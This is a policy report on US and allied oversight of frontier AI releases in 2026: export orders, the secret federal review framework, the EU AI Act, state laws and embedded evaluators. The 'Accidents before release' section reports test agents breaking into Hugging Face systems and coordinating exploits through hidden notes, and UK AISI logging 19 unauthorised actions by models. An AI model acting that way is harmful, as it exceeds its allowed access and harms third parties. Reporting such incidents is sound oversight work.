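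The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the laws are worded differently. "Adversary" and "subvert" suggest hostility more strongly than "manipulate" does. If both rulings stand, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of the systems that section 4713 covers, but it cannot order its contractors to drop Anthropic altogether. Lin never required the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic. On October 13 the company asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to, because it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018.

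Lin's decision is only a partial guide to a fight over an export order. Several of Anthropic's victories in her court depended on the Administrative Procedure Act, which a company could not use against an export order, though it could still bring free speech and due process claims. Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies, which both suggest hostility to Anthropic. But Amazon's report also gave officials a reason unrelated to anything Anthropic had said. Anthropic lost entirely before Lin only on its claim that the president had exceeded his powers, which is close to the argument that a company fighting an export order would most need to win. Legion had also filed its case in Washington, where the D.C. Circuit's rulings bind the trial judge.

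### Which promises survive

A government order can make it illegal for a developer to keep a promise, most clearly a promise of access. Even if Anthropic signed a ten-year contract to provide Mythos 5 to a hospital group, a licence requirement would let the government cut off the group's foreign staff overnight. An order could just as easily block a promised launch date or early access for a foreign tester such as UK AISI. Better contract wording cannot prevent this, but it can settle who bears the loss. A developer can promise refunds, a weaker model as a substitute, and immediate notice of any order that it may lawfully disclose. Anthropic could have kept all of these promises in June, when Opus 4.8 kept running.

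Promises of restraint are harder to override, because an export order can forbid a developer to supply someone but cannot force it to supply anyone. Anthropic could obey the June letter and still refuse ransomware requests, keep its weights secret and exclude customers it distrusted. It also kept its ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons after the Pentagon's designation, though it lost a major customer as a result. Anthropic expected to lose billions of dollars, and a company in that position may not always make the same choice. The Defense Production Act is the more serious threat to these promises, since Hegseth proposed using it to compel supply. He never did, so nobody knows whether a court would have allowed it.

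A developer can also promise its partners that it will challenge a doubtful order in court, and no export licence rule can prevent that. Anthropic fought the Pentagon's designation in two courts at once, but a customer filed the one known lawsuit over the June letter.

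## June to December 2026: government approval of early users and the unpublished framework

On June 26, the day Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 back for a list of approved American organisations, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies that the government had also approved. The administration had asked OpenAI to limit the launch but had not ordered it to, and OpenAI agreed.

### Twenty companies for GPT-5.6

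The request came from two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that the company thought it might have to stagger the launch but did not expect to need officials' approval for each customer.

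Two days before the launch, Altman discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI's results partly support that comparison. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that Sol, the strongest of the model's three versions, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third as many output tokens. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and the building blocks of exploits but did not assemble a complete attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it below "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety policy.

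The restriction also covered the two cheaper versions, Terra and Luna. Terra performed about as well overall as GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April. Officials may have had a reason to include both versions, since each got better at writing exploits when it had more time to reason. But concern about Mythos-like models is a weak justification for holding back a mid-range one.

OpenAI's three accounts of the approval process differ in tone but could describe the same procedure. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report in The Information cited by McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In public, OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It told Fortune that it sent names and the government gave feedback, according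 to Roytburg and Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. That feedback amounts to approval if OpenAI waits for an answer about each name and drops the ones officials dislike.

ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) noted that the government had published no criteria for choosing the customers and that OpenAI had not named them on launch day. A company that officials had removed from the list might never have found out. Anthropic's partners were in a slightly better position because Lutnick's letter about Mythos 5 had a list attached, while OpenAI's customers had only an informal understanding, much like the one that had failed to protect Anthropic's partners two weeks earlier.

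Anthropic had let its Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview only for defensive work. OpenAI announced no such limit, so the approved companies apparently also got a head start with a better general-purpose coding model.

Late on July 7 OpenAI announced that it would open the model to everyone, and it did so on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, cited an Axios report that the White House had cleared the launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. OpenAI had accepted the delay as the quickest route to a broad launch, but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default", partly because it kept good tools from cyber defenders.

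### What people know about the framework

Both sides had described the GPT-5.6 arrangement as a stopgap until agencies finished the voluntary review that Executive Order 14409 called for. On August 3, a White House official announced that the agencies had met the August 1 deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on August 4 officials went through the final version with those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and a few others, and that the companies agreed to it.

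The order classified the cyber benchmark and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework itself, which the administration still kept private. The official said that being unclassified did not mean the government would "broadcast them to everyone". Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents therefore comes from people whom officials briefed, as reported in Nolan and Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework*. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) listed some of the questions that companies still had after the meeting.

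| Subject | What sources described | What they left unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | Where either line falls |
| Open-weight models | Excluded, with a statement that the framework does not restrict them after release | Whether a developer could submit one anyway |
| Timing | Up to 30 days with the government, using a version close to release | How a developer starts a review, and how long one takes in practice |
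| Handling | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on employees' access | Which employees |
| Reviewers | Officials from several parts of the administration | Who sees the model |
| Trusted partners | Early access for some | Which ones, and whether foreign governments qualify |

The models covered by the definition will change over time, because a state-of-the-art model in August may be ordinary by the following spring. The definition may also be broader than the order, which directed the NSA to measure only cyber skills, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons. The classified benchmark presumably gives officials a clearer test of hacking ability, but they share it with developers only "as appropriate".

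Asking for a nearly finished model fixes a weakness in the spring tests, when UK AISI and METR often worked with earlier checkpoints than the ones customers received. But a developer that learns of a serious problem a month before launch has less time to retrain the model, and it can't sell the finished product in the meantime.

The limit on employees could be the most important provision or a routine one, depending on which employees it covers. Nolan read it as a limit on the developer's own staff, who would have to use their new model less, or not at all, while the government examined it. That would be a large concession. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced it, and a 30-day restriction would have covered most of that period. But the wording Axios reported, "employees would be limited from accessing models", could also refer to the people handling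 the copy under review, which would make it an ordinary security precaution.

### A rulebook for the companies in the room

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy non-profit, objected that a rulebook meant to protect the public does not work if only technology companies can read it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that groups on the left and right wanted the government to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. By then, federal agencies had also been sued over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including who had access to the document.

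The risk of cheating justifies hiding the test questions, but not the rest of the framework. Publishing any list of reviewing offices, time limit or procedure for objecting would not help anyone train a model to cheat.

The secrecy favours large companies, though perhaps less than Stan's title suggests. Axios' sources expected the framework to exclude many developers with weaker systems, who would then neither face the reviews nor receive the briefings. The secrecy mainly disadvantages a company approaching the frontier for the first time, which would have to ask officials what the framework's threshold is, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had helped to draft the document.

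### GPT-6 Astra and the November releases

The review of GPT-6 Astra is the best documented under the new arrangements. On August 7, three days after the White House meeting, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in the unfinished model and would slow its development. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay.

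Further tests confirmed the suspicion. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In another test, it built an attack that took control of a computer when the browser opened a file. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical".

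The government reviewed Astra too. Altman called the review a "productive process" at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model on September 3, first to organisations in its own Daybreak Access program and over the following days to paying ChatGPT customers and developers. For the most advanced security work, OpenAI admitted a small group of testers and planned to add defenders through a tier called Daybreak Blue. It described these as its own decisions and did not mention government approval of any user.

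Astra, which OpenAI rated Critical, reached the public with fewer visible government conditions than GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had rated lower. Timing may be one reason. In June, officials were still improvising when OpenAI was ready to launch GPT-5.6, whereas they reviewed Astra before its launch. OpenAI's own 27-day delay was long enough for most of a 30-day review. Astra's stronger safeguards may be another reason. It refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Either explanation would be reassuring, but without the government's findings or criteria, outsiders can't rule out that officials had simply become more comfortable with OpenAI.

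OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, includes test results from UK AISI, so the framework's unpublished rules did not stop the British government's institute from testing the model.

Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI pulled the next release, GPT-6.1, in late September after widespread security worries. It is unclear whether the government had any part in that decision.

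Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It offered Fable to all users and invited organisations to apply for Mythos through its verification programs for security and the life sciences (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic decides most of those applications itself. The government has a continuing and public role in choosing users only in the top security tier, where it reviews applications jointly with Anthropic.

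OpenAI followed on November 17 with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated both Critical for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

SecureBio, a private evaluator that tests models for biological risks, has described its part in that launch in more detail than the government has described any of its reviews. It received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. With the outer classifiers switched off, an early variant of the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request, and SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the variants with full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout, so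 the finding concerned a backup layer. The test is still a rare public example of outside testing that led a developer to change a model before launch.

| Release | Known government role | First users | Who approved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, June 26 | Testing, a request to limit the launch, then clearance | About 20 companies | The government, from names OpenAI sent |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | Voluntary review | Organisations in Daybreak Access | OpenAI, by its own account |
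| Mythos 5.2, November 9 | Joint review of applicants for the top security tier | Verified security and biomedical organisations | Anthropic, with the government for the top tier |
| Fable 5.2, November 9 | Not clear | The public | Nobody |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 17 | Not clear | The public | Nobody |

In June, Anthropic promised officials early access, so they may well have examined its November models before release. But because the framework is unpublished, outsiders usually learn of a review only when a company or an official chooses to mention it.

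### What Gold Eagle took over

The Next Web called the review framework the companion to Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that the June order required. Gold Eagle looks for flaws in software, while the framework identifies models that are unusually good at finding such flaws.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse took over some coordination from the company programs. In spring, Anthropic chose which open-source projects to scan and when to report its findings, so a maintainer could receive a second report of the same flaw from OpenAI. The clearinghouse can merge duplicate reports and rank them against reports from other sources.

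Companies still do most of the work. They decide who may use their models, except when officials take part, and they monitor those users. They also pay for much of the repair effort, for example through the credits Anthropic announced in August. Gold Eagle can coordinate only the findings that companies choose to send.

### Is this licensing?

On paper, participation is voluntary, since the order disclaims any authority for compulsory licensing and sets no penalty for companies that stay out. OpenAI called its June launch limits voluntary, and Altman later praised the review of Astra. Axios' source denied that the administration was treating GPT-5.6 more strictly and said this was how it handled models of that strength.

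Critics across the political spectrum focus instead on what happened after Trump signed the disclaimer. Ten days later, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline, and two weeks after that OpenAI let officials approve its customers. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that no single step amounted to a licensing regime but that together they did. *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and treated the limits on Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, expected the result to be more arbitrary and burdensome than anything the Biden administration had done.

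A company may have reason to comply with such a request even if it thinks punishment is unlikely. Suppose a developer loses one unit for each day a launch is delayed, and five for each day a model is offline after customers have built their work around it. OpenAI then lost at most 13 units from its 13-day delay, while an order like the one that kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days would take away 95. Complying therefore loses less on average whenever the chance of such an order is above 13/95, or about 14%. The daily losses are invented, but OpenAI made its decision while Fable 5 was still offline, when it could reasonably have put the chance above 14%.

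However, the June order is weaker evidence about the framework than critics suggest. The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, so Anthropic had not refused a review. It had refused to withdraw a model that was already on sale, because it considered the jailbreak at issue minor. No developer is known to have declined a review under the August framework, so nobody knows whether the government would interfere with the launch if one did.

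Courts would probably stop a compulsory permit system that had no statute behind it, as Just Security argued, so a developer can challenge a denied permit. This protects companies less than it seems to, because a court has very little to strike down when a developer has merely agreed to a government request.

A proper licence would also give applicants published criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal, none of which OpenAI's customers had in June. Informal approval can therefore be easier than licensing for a company that officials like and much harsher for one they don't. The Center for American Progress imagined officials giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election while refusing it to the Democratic National Committee. It offered no evidence that anything like this had happened, and it accepted that the action against Mythos might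 have been legitimate. It objected that the public might never know if officials did abuse the power.

"Licensing" describes the GPT-5.6 launch fairly well, because OpenAI had a finished product and waited for officials to approve its first customers and then to clear it for sale to everyone else. The word fits the autumn less well, because OpenAI delayed Astra under its own policy and there is no public sign that officials picked its first users. The pressure may have eased, or developers may have learned to settle everything with officials before announcing a launch, and outsiders would not be able to tell which.

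### The open-weight gap

None of this applies to open-weight models. Anthropic and OpenAI can withhold only their own weights, and the framework does not cover open models. How much this matters depends on how far open models lag behind the two companies' models.

Sebastian Raschka calculated from general benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six (*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, December 2026). Epoch AI found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). The cybersecurity gap is the better basis for a rough forecast of how long a restriction on hacking skills can work.

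| Closed model | First offered to anyone outside on | Open-weight match in cyber skills, if the gap holds |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 7, 2026, officially | October to November 2026 |
| Mythos 5 | June 9, 2026 | December 2026 to January 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | March to April 2027 |

The dates could easily be wrong by months. Gaps vary by benchmark, and Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview to the public, so measuring the gap against models on general sale would give a later date for the first match. But on this estimate, the head start Glasswing gave its partners in April had largely run out by December.

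A 30-day review also uses up about a third of a three-month head start, or roughly a sixth of one lasting six to seven months. Defenders may spend that month waiting as well. The delays don't add up from one model to the next as long as developers keep training during each review, but they still push the whole schedule of American releases back by up to a month. That is a small part of the danger Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described when it warned that limits on release could hand Chinese rivals a victory.

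Excluding open models from review before release loses little for now. The open models that most worry US officials come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which are unlikely to give the NSA access for a month, and American open models are probably too far behind to count as state of the art. The exclusion would matter a great deal if an American company decided to publish the weights of a model as capable as Astra, because review is most valuable when nobody can undo the release.

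Nolan found that developers of open models were divided over the exclusion. It could help them catch up by sparing them a review. But some feared that customers would start to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and some did not know whether they could volunteer a model for review.

### Accidents before release

Access lists and pre-release reviews also do little to prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still testing it. In the summer OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into systems at Hugging Face during a cyber test. The agents, which had been struggling with their tasks, began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository in early May and later used it to share partial exploits and divide up the work. An unreleased model was involved, so there were no customers to vet, and a review of a nearly finished version would have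 come too late. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its security. Meta soon reported that one of its models had broken into another company's service after an outside tester misconfigured a test.

Tests run by a government body carry this danger too. In July UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safety classifiers. US reviewers may also have to switch off safeguards to measure a model's full abilities, so the secure storage and detailed logs in the August framework matter for this danger as well as for preventing theft.

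## Other governments: access for allies, European law and US state law

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies, so the US government can order them to withhold a model from other countries. A foreign agency that wanted Mythos in 2026 had to ask Anthropic for it, and from June it also needed the US government not to object. But the software flaws that such models find affect other countries too. A Dutch power company runs many of the same programs as an American one, so a criminal with a comparable model could attack both.

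### Asking Anthropic for Mythos

The UK got access first, through UK AISI, which tested Mythos Preview in April. The Asia Business Daily's *Actively Seeking Participation in "Project Glasswing"* quoted a South Korean legislator, Lee Haemin, who complained that month that Britain had access and Korea did not. But UK AISI had the model only to measure how dangerous it was, while members of Project Glasswing used it to find flaws in their own systems. A government that only tests a model learns what threats to expect, but still has to find and fix the flaws in its hospitals' software.

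According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU countries demanded access to Mythos after learning that it had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments rely on. No European institution could see those findings. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, to get access to the model. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing, citing short notice. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco at the end of the month, and within days Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

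Other governments gained access to Mythos through Glasswing's expansion on June 2. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, confirmed the same day that the government had joined and was using the model through its national cybersecurity centre, according to Global News' *Canada has access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI model, minister says* (2026). A day later, South Korea's science ministry announced that the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) had also joined, according to Reuters' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic's Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*.

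Anthropic had offered ENISA access to Mythos, but an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not yet have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* cites a Financial Times report that the two sides were still negotiating terms, including how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

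Anthropic made these choices after consulting the US government. The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos*, summarising the Washington Post, reported that the company took several days to name the organisations it had added to the government-approved list, and that officials began to consider export controls during that delay. KISA and Canada's cyber centre had no part in that dispute, although its outcome could determine whether they kept access to the model.

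### Allies and the June order

The export order of June 12 made no exception for allies. KISA lost the model access it had announced nine days earlier, and Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom also lost access, according to The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026). Keir Starmer's government spent the weekend lobbying the White House for a British exemption and was reportedly told there was "zero chance" of one (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn the lesson and diversify (Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

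Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the organisations that regained Mythos 5 two weeks later were all American. Because the government also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, a Korean engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 while Korea's cybersecurity agency could not.

| Public body | Before June 12 | Effect of the order | Afterwards |
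|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Tested Mythos Preview and early versions of Mythos 5 | Britain sought an exemption and failed to get one | Tested GPT-6 Astra, but reportedly not Mythos 5.1, before launch |
| Canada's cyber centre | Access confirmed June 2 | The order covered it | Eligible from June 30, subject to talks between Anthropic and Washington |
| KISA, South Korea | Access confirmed June 3 | Lost access | The same |
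| ENISA, EU | Offer, with terms under negotiation | Anthropic could not carry out the offer | Testing Mythos 5 by September 10 |

ENISA waited just over 100 days between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's confirmation that testing had begun. The export controls were in force for only 18 of those days. Negotiations over secure access probably caused much of the remaining delay, though Anthropic was also still clearing foreign partners with the US government after the controls ended.

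Chatham House argued that cutting off allied safety institutes leaves the US less prepared for a crisis that crosses borders, because it weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need. Yoo (2026) reports in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* that officials from those institutes made a more modest request at a meeting in Seoul in July. They wanted the US to share relevant information earlier, before it took similar action again.

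The G7 countries discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for access to the most capable models. A paper publicised by the University of Surrey advised mid-sized countries to negotiate guarantees with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. This advice is sensible after the events of June, but the US would have to agree to limit its own power to cut off a model, which it had just refused to do for Britain. Chatham House feared that a scheme for a few countries would leave the others further behind.

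### Britain and Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving it to UK AISI first. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* cites the Financial Times as reporting that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable US organisations did get access. UK officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to stay in line with the Trump administration.

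Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thought this was only the beginning, because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, was more worried about safety. He thought UK AISI had more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart, so excluding UK AISI would make testing worse for everyone.

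Anthropic gave no public reason for its refusal. The reason may have been narrower than protectionism, such as the supply-chain incident during the institute's own tests of Mythos 5. OpenAI, which faces the same administration, let the institute test GPT-6 Astra in the same period, so one refusal is weak evidence of a national policy. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex concluded that an institute that depends on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory.

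### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers these models wherever their developers are based, provided the developers supply them in the EU. It sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. It does not need the Commission's approval to launch the model.

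The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that follows the code has a simpler way to show that it obeys the law. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, and Meta refused. The code's safety chapter asks companies to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to the companies' own tests. It makes two exceptions:

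- The company can show that the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already been through the process.
- The company looked for suitable evaluators early enough and could not find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories should also give enough outside evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. This goes further than the 2023 White House pledges, which did not specify a level of access. But the company still chooses the evaluators, and a bad result does not automatically stop a launch.

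The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. From August 2, 2026, it can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through an API or to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

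An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026, days before these powers began. It delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, until December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It did not delay the Commission's powers over the most capable models.

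Using those powers takes staff, and The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reported that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, began with a team of 36. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wants the office to be able to test models' offensive cyber skills itself instead of relying on what developers report. It described the EU as "queuing" for access to a threat aimed at its own infrastructure.

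ENISA's access to Mythos 5 is a doubtful example of the AI Act at work, although The Next Web treated it as one of the first clear ones. ENISA does not enforce these rules, and Anthropic had offered it the model in May, before the Commission could compel anything. In September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic", according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The approaching deadline may well have made Anthropic keener to finish the talks, but the Commission has not said so. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release, with no comparable public dispute.

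### When Brussels demands what Washington forbids

IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quoted Regnier in May promising that once the Commission's new powers started in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. The June export order came about four weeks later.

Suppose that order had still been in force in August, and the Commission had formally demanded access to evaluate the model. Anthropic would have risked criminal penalties in the US if it had complied without a licence, and a European fine if it had refused. A fine of 3% of turnover would be €900 million for a company with a turnover of €30 billion. An American company would almost certainly obey the American order, because its executives live under US jurisdiction. The Commission would probably take the order into account when setting the fine, though EU law does not guarantee this.

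The simplest solution was a US licence for the Commission's testers. The Commission could also have appointed American experts to test the model inside the United States and report to Brussels. A general summary of their findings would probably have been safe to send, but a working exploit copied from the model's answers might not have been, since the US government's case already depended on treating answers as exports.

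Anthropic could also have kept Mythos 5 out of the EU to weaken the Commission's claim over it. But Fable 5, the same underlying model, was meant for customers everywhere, and the Commission could argue that selling Fable 5 in Europe lets it examine Mythos 5 too. That argument would be much weaker for a model that a company offers only to American partners, even if the model could find flaws in every European bank.

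In the end the conflict never arose. The US withdrew its controls on June 30, 33 days before the Commission's powers began.

### California and New York

Two US states also have laws on frontier models. These laws mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report accidents, and neither lets officials demand a model for testing.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose to what extent outside evaluators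 were involved, though a company that used none can comply by saying so.

These rules also apply to restricted releases. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it offers it to outside organisations for their own use, even if the public can't have it, but not when it lends it to a tester for evaluation. Developers must also summarise for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. This is the only part of either state law that clearly covers the weeks before Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to anyone. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Fines go up to $1 million per violation.

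New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely but allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident. It creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature dropped that ban, which was the provision closest to a power to stop a launch.

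The Trump administration wants a single federal standard instead of state laws. In a December 2025 executive order, summarized by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold certain broadband grants from states that had them. He also asked for a federal law to displace state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. The exceptions named in the order did not include frontier safety.

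An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Withholding the broadband grants is also legally risky, because the Supreme Court requires conditions on federal money to relate to the program and not be coercive. In 1987 it let Congress withhold 5% of highway money from states with a low drinking age, since the money and the condition both concerned safe travel. The connection between rural broadband and a report on AI risks is harder to see. By June 2026, the Justice Department had joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That law does not regulate frontier safety. Congress had only a draft bill that would temporarily displace some state laws.

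State laws matter more now that the federal review is secret. A developer can take part in that review without telling anyone, but California's SB 53 still requires it to publish information about the same model. SB 53 lets companies withhold details for national security reasons, so a developer could probably satisfy both governments by publishing less.

### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who succeeded Starmer as prime minister, wants countries to agree on common rules during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. On November 30 he proposed basing a Manchester Compact on four "guardrails". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes them in general terms. Burnham added some detail before a parliamentary committee, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

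| Guardrail | What it would ask of developers | Closest existing arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Make sure that people can tell when a model is going wrong and step in | The EU duty to reduce systemic risks |
| Openness | Tell governments and the public about known risks, and report incidents quickly | The reporting deadlines in California and New York |
| Independent checks | Let outside experts check how the company manages risks, possibly from inside it | The EU code's outside evaluators |
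| AI for good | Keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them | The companies' own access programs |

There is no treaty text yet, and no penalty for a company that ignores the guardrails. UK AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. In the meantime, Burnham has asked companies to be open about risks and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He told the committee that some people in the leading laboratories were worried and wanted governments to intervene. When committee member Liam Byrne asked whether the companies would accept the principles, Burnham pointed to these conversations but announced no commitments.

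The US is the largest obstacle, since most of the models concerned are American. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Trump rejected global AI rules of the kind Burnham was seeking. Despite pressure from Parliament, Britain wants an international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

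Even if the US agreed, the third guardrail might not help Britain much. A developer could satisfy a rule about "independent experts" by using only American ones. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic did roughly this with Mythos 5.1. UK AISI could be sure of seeing the next model only if the compact gave foreign testers a right of access and the US promised not to block that access with an export order.

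## October to December 2026: evaluators working inside the companies

In spring 2026, outside testers usually had a few days or weeks with a model that was nearly ready for release. They could not search the developer's records, watch the training or ask engineers what had gone wrong. In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let some evaluators do some of these things. These embedded evaluators work for an outside body but are based inside the developer, and at best they have nearly as much access as an employee.

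### Why test from the inside?

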